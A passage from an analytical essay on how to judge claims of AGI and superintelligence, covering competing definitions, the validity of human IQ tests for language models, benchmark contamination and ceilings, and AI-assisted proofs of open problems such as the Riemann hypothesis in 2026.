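- *Models lack some human abilities.* Humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, so no intelligence has to be universal.
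- *Models don't act on their own.* Autonomy makes a system more consequential, and calls for more care from its designers, but does not add to its intelligence.

Each answer is effective against a critic who treats one flaw as disqualifying. It is less effective against one who says that the flaws are worse in machines, or that machines have several of them at once. Most people misremember things occasionally, but a person who could store no new memories at all would need constant care.

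*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the argument shifts from "general intelligence", an ordinary description, to "Artificial General Intelligence", a technical term with its own history. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that by the term's historical standards, models fell short because they lacked lasting goals, struggled with long tasks and relied on people to set and check their work. In spring 2026, Todd pointed out in *Do we already have AGI?* that leading models could not finish a children's Pokémon game, which takes several days but is simpler and better defined than most office jobs.

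Quattrociocchi and colleagues also reject judging intelligence by behaviour alone. They cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models remained confident. This difference matters to anyone who relies on a model's judgement. But researchers found it by observing behaviour, so the study is a better argument for widening behavioural tests than for abandoning them.

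### A framework for judging the claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) proposes a procedure for judging definitions of AGI rather than a new definition. The procedure rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it supplies a usable test, requires breadth, is clear about autonomy, names a comparison group, and keeps a stable meaning over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, and who can certify or change it.

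Aguilera Briones then tried out a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdict depends on the kind of definition:

| What the definition counts | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing human workers | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
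| A place in the *Levels of AGI* table | No, the systems were at Emerging |
| Matching a whole human ability profile | No, because of gaps such as memory |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | No, because of low scores on ARC-AGI-2 |

The claim requires an AI to outscore well-educated adults on many tasks, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require it to match them on every ability. The claim sounds strong because it mentions the same well-educated adult that they use as their standard.

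In this exercise, tests adapted from psychology earned the top rating for usability, breadth and comparison group, and partial ratings for clarity about autonomy and for stability. The top rating for usability means only that different examiners can follow the same procedure. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the adapted questions measure the same property in machines as in people, a question that a century of research on human test-takers can't settle.

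One person chose the definitions, rated them and applied them, so others still need to check the ratings. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is out of date. The low scores on ARC-AGI-2 came from a 2025 competition, and AI systems have since done far better on that benchmark, so the "no" for learning unfamiliar tasks would be much harder to defend today.

### The choices behind every threshold

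These definitions differ mainly in whom they compare the machine with, which tasks they count, how they combine the results, and whether they require the machine to act unaided.

| Threshold | Compared with | Tasks | How results combine | Unaided action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | Must win at most of it | Required |
| Morris and colleagues | Adults with each skill | Cognitive tasks, including learning | Must reach the level on most | Graded separately |
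| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten abilities | Plain average, with AGI at 100% | Not stated |
| Chen and colleagues | Individual people | Many domains | Overall judgement | Not required |

A comparison group that sounds ordinary can still set a very high standard. *A Definition of AGI* includes general-knowledge questions about the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in classical sculpture. Few well-educated adults could answer all three, though many could answer one.

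Google DeepMind's newer framework tries to fix this by testing real people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The machine's rank would be reported separately for each of ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. The paper counts a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. By that standard, most people have one too. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten.

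Choosing the tasks includes deciding which tools the machine may use. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. But if the system can look up answers, a test of historical memory becomes a test of searching, and a model would seem to grow more intelligent whenever it was connected to better software. The researchers say that, at a minimum, the people in the comparison should have the same tools.

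The definitions disagree most about whether a system must be able to act without human help. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems". Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, once proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million, which no system could do by only answering questions. Morris and colleagues instead grade autonomy on its own scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone, because people may choose to keep a very capable system under close control. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also treats autonomy as separate from the ability to learn.

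A model that could answer any question an expert might ask, but never acted on its own initiative, would therefore count as AGI under Chen and colleagues' definition but not under OpenAI's. Anyone defining superintelligence must also decide whether to require initiative. Bostrom's definition mentions only cognitive performance, and his 2014 book discusses superintelligent "oracles" that do nothing except answer questions.

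## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Most ways of deciding whether a machine has reached general intelligence compare its answers with people's on tests written for people. Psychologists know what a high score means for a person because they have compared many people's scores with what those people went on to do. Hardly anyone has done the same for machines, so we can't assume that a model with a gifted person's score has a gifted person's ability.

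### What makes a score informative

An IQ test samples a few mental tasks, such as completing a grid of shapes. It is useful because people who do well on it also tend to do well at things it leaves out, such as school and complicated jobs. Psychologists call a test *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. By one common definition, this requires that the attribute being measured exists and that differences in it cause differences in scores.

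Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2026, first circulated July 2025) that a test valid for people need not be valid for machines. Test designers choose questions and set scoring by studying a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Outside that population, a score may mean something else. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not show that the robot was dead.

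The same kind of exam can measure different things in the same people when they take it a second time. In *Nonhuman Intelligence*, the blogger Cremieux describes a study of students who sat a medical school admissions exam twice. Their first scores correlated with intelligence but not with memory. On the second attempt, the correlation with intelligence fell and the correlation with memory rose sharply. Only the first scores predicted the students' grades over three years. A model that has seen millions of exam questions in training may be more like a student on the second attempt.

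### How researchers check for measurement invariance

A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if takers with the same underlying ability can expect the same scores, whichever group they belong to. To check this, researchers usually start with a simple model of how ability produces a score on each question or subtest:

X = α + λ × ξ + ε

- X is the taker's score.
- ξ (xi) is the taker's ability, in standard deviations above or below the human average.
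- λ (lambda) is the *loading*, the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds.
- α (alpha) is the *intercept*, the score that a taker of average ability can expect.
- ε (epsilon) is noise, such as lucky guesses.

Researchers estimate the loadings and intercepts separately for each group. They check first that the questions group into the same factors, then that the loadings match, and then that the intercepts match. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, stresses that people's scores can be compared with a model's only if the intercepts match too.

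Suppose people of average ability score 10 on an arithmetic subtest, and each standard deviation of ability adds 2 points. Arithmetic is easy for machines, so a machine of average general ability scores 16, and each standard deviation still adds 2 points. The human formula would put that machine (16 − 10) / 2 = 3 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 145. The subtest would rank the machines correctly against each other but overstate each one's general ability by 45 IQ points relative to people.

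It is also unclear what counts as a group of machine test-takers. Researchers could treat each model as one test-taker, or treat one model as a whole population and each run of it as a separate test-taker. Sühr and colleagues leave this question open. A large public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are adaptations of a few originals, so they are not 4,500 independent test-takers.

### Personality questionnaires and reasoning tests

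The clearest failures of invariance come from personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard 60-statement questionnaire 100 times. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading in people is 0.60, so open-mindedness explains about 0.60², or 36%, of the differences in their answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%. GPT-4 also answered 18 of the statements identically every time, which left no variation to analyse.

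Lin collects similar results from other studies. Some models agreed that they were introverts and also that they were extroverts. Models' moral judgements changed when researchers relabelled "Case 1" as "(A)". In factor analyses of models' questionnaire answers, the factors often reflected which way the statements were scored rather than the traits they described.

These failures bear on IQ tests less than they may seem to. Personality tests ask takers to describe themselves, so a model can give any answer without being wrong. A habit of agreeing with statements won't help it solve a puzzle, which has a correct answer. A model that solves 30 out of 35 new puzzles is good at solving such puzzles, but it is uncertain whether that ability extends beyond them as it does in people.

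Direct evidence about reasoning tests is thinner. Cremieux gave Claude 3 Opus 26 matrix puzzles, typed out in words, 50 times and tried to compare the results with a human sample. Claude's answers hardly varied between runs, so Cremieux could not run an invariance test, which checks whether a test measures the same thing in different groups. The groups of people in the sample largely agreed on which puzzles were hard, but the puzzles Claude solved bore almost no relation to the ones people solved. To see whether the typed format was responsible, Cremieux gave the typed version to 36 more people, and their results resembled other people's, not Claude's. This was an informal exercise with one model from 2024. It suggests that Claude solved the puzzles differently from people, though its method could still be a good one.

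A human test can overrate or underrate a machine, depending on its wording. Small changes in wording have sometimes shown that a model was relying on a shortcut. On one test of whether a taker can follow another person's false belief, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when an object was on a box instead of in it, according to Lin. Wording can also hide an ability. GPT-4 failed a test about social blunders when researchers asked whether the speaker knew something, because it tended not to commit to an answer without certainty. It did well when they asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know.

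### Full cognitive batteries

A single puzzle test covers very little, so some researchers have given models the wider range of tasks that a psychologist would give a patient. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted most of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used clinical IQ test. They left out the parts that require handling blocks or a pencil, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. These are the results for five models from 2024, on the usual scale with a mean of 100:

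| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Hardly anyone has a profile like GPT-4 Turbo's. If working memory and perceptual reasoning correlated at 0.6 among people, a 100-point gap between them would be more than seven standard deviations from the expected gap. Averaging its scores in the three columns would give an IQ of 112, which doesn't describe any of its abilities.

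Even the high scores may not measure the same ability in a model as in a person. In the working memory tests, a psychologist reads out a string of digits and the person has to hold them in mind. A model that receives the digits as text can keep referring back to them, as a person could with a sheet of paper, so for the model much of the test is about reading accurately.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) includes a test that is hard for people and models for different reasons. The taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. Models received a full record of their earlier moves. The 11 human participants scored 0.900 out of 1 from memory and 0.981 with the record, so the hard part for them was remembering. Several models did badly even with the record, particularly when they had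 to read the boxes from a picture. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with the picture alone and 0.989 when text accompanied it.

The researchers also used Raven's matrices, the kind of puzzle on the Mensa Norway test. People solved about 81% of the picture puzzles, but nine people who tried puzzles made of letters and symbols solved about 44%. Models did better on the text. The two sets contained different puzzles, so format does not explain the whole gap. Still, a model that reads descriptions of visual puzzles is not taking the test that the publisher's norms apply to, and those norms could well be too strict for it.

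In people, matrix puzzles are among the best single indicators of general ability. If they measured the same thing in models, a model's score on them should predict how well it does on other tasks. Across the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence against reading a model's Mensa score as a measure of general intelligence, but it is weak because, with ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

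Another of their results points the other way. They checked whether the same versions of the tests were hard for models and people. The correlation with people was near zero or negative for eight of the ten models, but it was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, about the same as between one person and another. More capable models may be coming to resemble people in which versions are hard for them. Two models are too few to establish this, and the opposite pattern in Humanity's First Exam, which included much newer models, is evidence against it.

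Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also built a harder battery, since models had reached the top of several Wechsler scales. It asks for strings of up to 1,600 digits, while the Wechsler strings stop at nine. They gave it to six Gemini models, including these three:

| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing strings of digits | 39% | 89% | 100% |
| Algebra problems in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
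| Equivalent problems in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing visual patterns | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

The paper concludes that visual ability has lagged so far behind that current designs may have a basic limitation, but its newest results don't fit this very well. Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well on the picture algebra as on the written version, and it scored 16 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at spotting missing parts. The 2024 profile of excellent language and very poor vision is out of date, although vision was still the weaker side.

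### Contamination and unpublished questions

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. Mensa Norway's puzzles have been online for years, so Maxim Lott of TrackingAI had a second set written and kept it off the internet. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 120 on the public test and about 95, below the human average, on the unpublished one.

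The gap has since narrowed. CryptoSlate reported scores of 136 and 116 for o3 in April 2025. xAI's Grok-4 Expert Mode later scored 136 and 126, according to AIgazine. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became the first model to pass 130 on the unpublished test.

| Model | Public test | Unpublished test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | 120 | 95 | 25 |
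| o3 (2025) | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Grok-4 Expert Mode | 136 | 126 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | at most 145 | 136 | at most 9 |

The last row uses the public test's official maximum of 145, which is partly why the gap has shrunk. A model good enough to score 160 would still get 145 on the public test, while its score on the unpublished test could keep rising. So we can't conclude from the smaller gap that developers have removed the public questions from their training data.

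The original gap may also not have been entirely due to contamination. SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* says that Lott's test was designed to be as difficult as Mensa's, but designers often misjudge difficulty. Researchers could check this by giving both tests to the same people. If they averaged ten points lower on the unpublished test, then ten points of o1's gap would have come from harder questions and only 15 from having seen the published ones.

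About 1 person in 122 scores 136 or higher. GPT-5.6 reached that score on questions it is unlikely to have seen, so memorised answers can't explain most of its success. An unpublished test doesn't rule out practice, though, because a developer can train a model on thousands of puzzles built from the same few rules. Most of the people used to set the norms had done only a few. Children also gain points on such tests when drilled, but that doesn't mean their intelligence has risen by the same amount.

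### Humanity's Last Exam and the problem of ceilings

Unlike contamination, which makes scores too high, a test's ceiling makes them too low. Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be hard enough that models would not reach its ceiling soon. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which require graduate-level knowledge of mathematics, the sciences and the humanities (University of Sydney, 2026). The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly.

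When the exam came out in early 2025, the best score was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools.

The starting score was low largely because of how the organisers chose the questions. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and a model can answer 600 of them. If the organisers keep only the other 400, the model scores zero on the finished exam. A second model can also answer 600 of the original questions, but 500 of these are ones the organisers removed and 100 are ones they kept. It scores 25% on the finished exam, although it is no better than the first model.

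Some of the early rise on the real exam probably happened this way, and tools account for some of the later rise. But models are largely good at the same things, so most of the rise to 74.2% must reflect real improvement. We can't tell from it how the models compare with people, since no single person could answer most of the questions.

Scores near the top of an exam are also harder to interpret because answer keys contain mistakes. If 10% of the official answers were wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 90%, and a model that scored 95% would have to match some of the wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, from the same makers. The original was useful for testing frontier models for less than two years. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now uses HLE-Diamond and lists the original as a legacy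 test, along with the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and a 2025 mathematics competition.

The same thing happened to the battery that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built to extend beyond human limits. The two newest of the six Gemini models got every working memory question right, and the researchers expect the battery to be too easy for future models.

Human test scores also become less informative near the top. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* compared the IQs that survey respondents reported from earlier tests with their results on a new one. The correlation was 0.6 among people who reported IQs below 140 and −0.02 among those who reported higher ones. Some people in the higher group probably exaggerated, and correlations shrink when scores are similar, but the author also thinks the new test stopped working somewhere between 130 and 140.

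### What very high scores predicted in people

If a genius-level score reliably led to great achievements in people, it would be more reasonable to expect such achievements from a machine with the same score. Two long studies followed high-scoring children into adulthood.

Lewis Terman, who adapted the Stanford-Binet test, began a long-term study of high-scoring children in California in 1921. He and his assistants selected more than 1,500 children, most with IQs of 140 or above. As adults they were far more likely than other Americans of their generation to have finished university and entered a profession, and some became prominent scientists. None won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman's team had tested as boys and turned away, each won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

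This story doesn't show that IQ is irrelevant to genius, as people often claim, because Nobel Prizes are so rare. Suppose 1 person in a million wins one, and an IQ above 140 makes winning a hundred times more likely. Among 1,500 such people we should expect 0.15 winners, so finding none is unsurprising. The two misses are more informative about the test, the Stanford-Binet, which at the time relied heavily on language. Later researchers have suggested that it overlooked children whose main strength was spatial reasoning.

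Terman's colleague Melita Oden later compared the 100 most successful men in the group with the 100 least successful. Their childhood IQs differed by only a few points. The successful men stood out more for their drive and persistence, and they had better-educated parents.

The second study began in 1971, when the psychologist Julian Stanley started looking for mathematically gifted children. Ordinary school tests were too easy to distinguish among the top students, so he gave 12-year-olds the SAT, a test meant for students about five years older. The researchers eventually identified 320 children in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported in 2013 that by age 38, about 44% had a doctorate or a professional degree in medicine or law, compared with about 2% of Americans. Even within the top 1%, the highest-scoring quarter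 had more doctorates and patents than the lowest-scoring quarter.

In people, higher scores continue to predict more achievement far above any usual cutoff for genius, provided the test is hard enough to detect the differences. This supports taking high scores seriously. But most of the 320 did not transform their fields, and those who did well spent the 25 years after the test learning, choosing problems and working with other people. A score at 12 was informative because those activities tended to follow it, and we don't yet know what follows when a model gets the same score.

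### Whether models with better scores do better work

Defenders of the tests can reply that models with higher scores also tend to write better software and contribute more to research, so the scores must measure something real. Haznitrama and colleagues found that their three tests together correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, although the picture puzzles alone barely correlated with it.

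The reply is persuasive about models. When choosing between two models for a difficult job, the one with the higher scores is usually the better choice. Sühr and colleagues accept that models often rank the same from one benchmark to another, and that benchmarks have driven progress for this reason.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that factor models, which psychologists use to look for a general ability behind test scores, often extract little more than a language model's size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so the factor researchers find is close to a count of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Formulas that computer scientists use to predict performance from size have a different fault, because they treat every score as exact and therefore fit random errors.

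Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where size affects a set of underlying abilities, and those abilities produce the scores with some error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than an ordinary factor model did, the suspicious dominant factor disappeared, and it predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than the formulas based on size. This makes it a better way to find out which abilities a benchmark measures. But the leaderboard includes no people, so its results can't show whether those abilities are the ones people have.

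To show that a score means the same thing in a machine, we would have to check that people and models with equal scores do equally well at work. On present evidence, they don't. In spring 2026, the best models scored 145 on the Mensa Norway test, but leading models could not finish a children's Pokémon game, which a person with that score would finish easily. The same models could discuss law, chemistry and medieval history better than almost anyone with an IQ of 145. Because the score overstates the models' ability at some tasks and understates it at others, no single correction to the score would work.

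Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to measure the intelligence of models and design new tests around the ways in which models differ. Such tests could use experiments that are impossible with people, such as asking a model the same question a thousand times with the answers in a different order, or giving every model the same extra practice before the test so that none has an unfair advantage. Researchers would still have to decide which population of models to calibrate the test on, which is difficult when the models change every few months.

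Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with humans, so tests calibrated only on machines, like the harder battery from Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, would not show whether any machine is superintelligent.

Researchers can still compare people and machines on the tasks themselves, without assuming that the results measure a shared trait. Doctors and models can diagnose the same patients, and programmers and models can fix the same faults. If the model does better, it is better at that task, whatever abilities it used. But the result covers only that task and others like it, so showing that a machine outdoes people in virtually all domains would take a great many such comparisons.

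## Evidence beyond human tests: open problems and exams no person can pass

Once a model outscores everyone it is compared with, we know that it has left the human range but not how far beyond it is. To measure that, researchers need tasks that nobody has managed, or measures that don't depend on human scores. The best evidence so far from previously unsolved tasks came in autumn 2026, when AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades.

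### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture that bears on how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that at every other zero the real part of *s* is exactly ½. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is always close to the true count. Below one million, for example, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis would guarantee an error of no more than about 550.

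Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write out an argument in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The proof probably contains more Lean than people have ever written.

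A computer check can go wrong if the code proves something other than the intended theorem or if the checking program has a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, addressed both problems within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library, where experts had already vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

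Individual mathematicians repeated the checks. Sutherland (2026) logged each of his in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Five of the 175,187 files hit one checker's default time limit, but they passed once he raised it. Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. It also passed Rubinstein's checks.

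The proof is therefore correct, but nobody fully understands it yet. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft written with three AI systems, still assumes thirteen statements. The mathematician Brian Conrad told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, on a number theorist's blog, arguing that having a proof no longer means understanding it.

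People also disagree about how much credit Claude deserves. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude to the corresponding situation in number theory. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

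Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the result needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that current AI could not have managed it alone. Alpöge's own account supports the first claim. Nobody has tested the second, which would mean giving the same model the problem without him. Persiflage admits to not knowing how to judge Alpöge's achievement, since it must reflect both skill at directing AI and access to better models than other mathematicians have. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to pay, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

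The achievement therefore belongs to a person and a machine together, and does not measure what the machine can do by itself. A person working alone may also eventually match it. Alessandro Masullo has written a separate draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Humans contributed much less to an October result on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. A 3-SAT formula joins many short conditions, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the solver must find out whether any choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. There are 2ⁿ possible choices for *n* variables, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables, so trying every one soon becomes impractical.

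Some methods are faster than brute force, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on how much faster they can be. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps. Researchers later showed that if the hypothesis is true, many other problems are hard as well.

OpenAI's AI proved it false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

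2^(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*),

leaving out constants and smaller factors. What matters is the fraction that multiplies *n*. Under the hypothesis it could never fall below *c*, but here it shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. It does so extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant, the fraction is 0.97 for a million variables, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

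The algorithm is therefore useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it merely tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the methods that practical solvers already use. But mathematicians had asked what is possible in principle, and many of them had built their work on a different answer.

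OpenAI released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and Szeider confirmed that the formal statement was the intended one. Anthropic published its own refutation the day after OpenAI's announcement. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler follow-up proofs within days.

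Marcus's objection to the Riemann proof doesn't apply here. A model solved by itself the part that specialists had been unable to solve since 1999. Systems at two companies did this at about the same time, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

### VP and VNP

The third result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, or matrix. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, they are

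determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

The determinant and the permanent follow the same pattern for larger grids. Each term is a product of numbers from the grid, with exactly one from each row and each column. The terms are added up, with minus signs on half of them for the determinant and none for the permanent. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs let a computer avoid most of this work and find the determinant with a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

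In the late 1970s, computer scientists conjectured that there is no shortcut for computing the permanent. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of the input size. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the two classes differ, which means no such shortcut exists over ordinary numbers. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs come with Lean versions.

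Proving that no shortcut exists for computing the permanent requires ruling out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, whereas the new method for 3-SAT is a single procedure that people can examine.

### Why an open problem is stronger evidence than an exam

An open problem has no answer key, so a model can't have memorised the solution. The comparison group is also much stronger. A top score on the Mensa Norway test puts a model ahead of most ordinary test-takers. The Riemann proof put Alpöge and Claude ahead of everyone who had tried in 167 years. That result comes close to meeting Google DeepMind's comparison with tens of thousands of experts, but only on one problem, and DeepMind requires the same on virtually all tasks.

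The proof surprised people who follow the field, which suggests that the problem had not simply become easy. Mowshowitz reports that, shortly before the proof appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one around 2035. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050.

But a list of successes can mislead, because developers choose what to announce. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. If the 372 were all of its successes, it had attempted more than 3,700. A mathematician with that record would be the most productive in history, but someone who gives such a system a single open problem should expect it to fail.

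This objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sees the proof as a warning, notes that people had named this problem in advance more often than any other.

The results leave open how far the ability extends. A computer's speed helps most where answers are quick to check, and one of Sutherland's checkers took just over three minutes to check all 17 million lines. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

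The models also worked on questions that people had posed. Proving an existing conjecture does not test the ability to choose a question worth a century of effort, which is a large part of what makes a great mathematician. Riemann saw that the zeros of his function mattered, and Impagliazzo and Paturi saw that one assumption about 3-SAT would connect dozens of other problems.

It is also unclear which of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence these results point to. A very long proof that draws on many branches of number theory could come from speed, patience and wide reading that no person could match, without requiring better thinking. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the problem because they expected a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If the Riemann proof contains such an idea, that would be a sign of higher-quality thinking. Two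 days after the proof's release, Marcus wrote that mathematicians had drawn no general lessons from it so far, but the much shorter version appeared three days later.

Some problems also remain unsolved. The best known is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. But Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the odds on one prediction market of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which he considers an overreaction. Fortnow acknowledges that he has been too cautious before. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his proofs, and he did not imagine that within five years it would be finding proofs itself.

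### Research judgement

Choosing which experiment to run is closer to ordinary research than proving a theorem is, because no program can certify that a choice was right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured this ability with eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model or human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Programming speed therefore gave no advantage, and the results depended mostly on judgement.

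Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt, so it would need about 43 hours of computing to reach a result that took the best expert 100. The best attempt was chosen separately for each task from among 24 recruited experts, so this combined human benchmark may have been better than any one expert's performance.

Unlike an IQ score, "2.3 times" measures how far apart two results are, because computing power has a natural unit. People can disagree about whether that gap is large enough to meet Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", but the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the growth was steady, they matched the best attempts only three or four months before Opus 5.5's result.

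TasteVal has limits. Its 24 recruits are unlikely to include the world's best researchers, and using computing power efficiently isn't the same as using time or money efficiently. It also supplies the eight tasks, so it doesn't test the ability to choose which problems a laboratory should work on, as a senior researcher must.

The research group Epoch AI takes another approach to measuring models without people. Its Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

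score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (ability − difficulty))),

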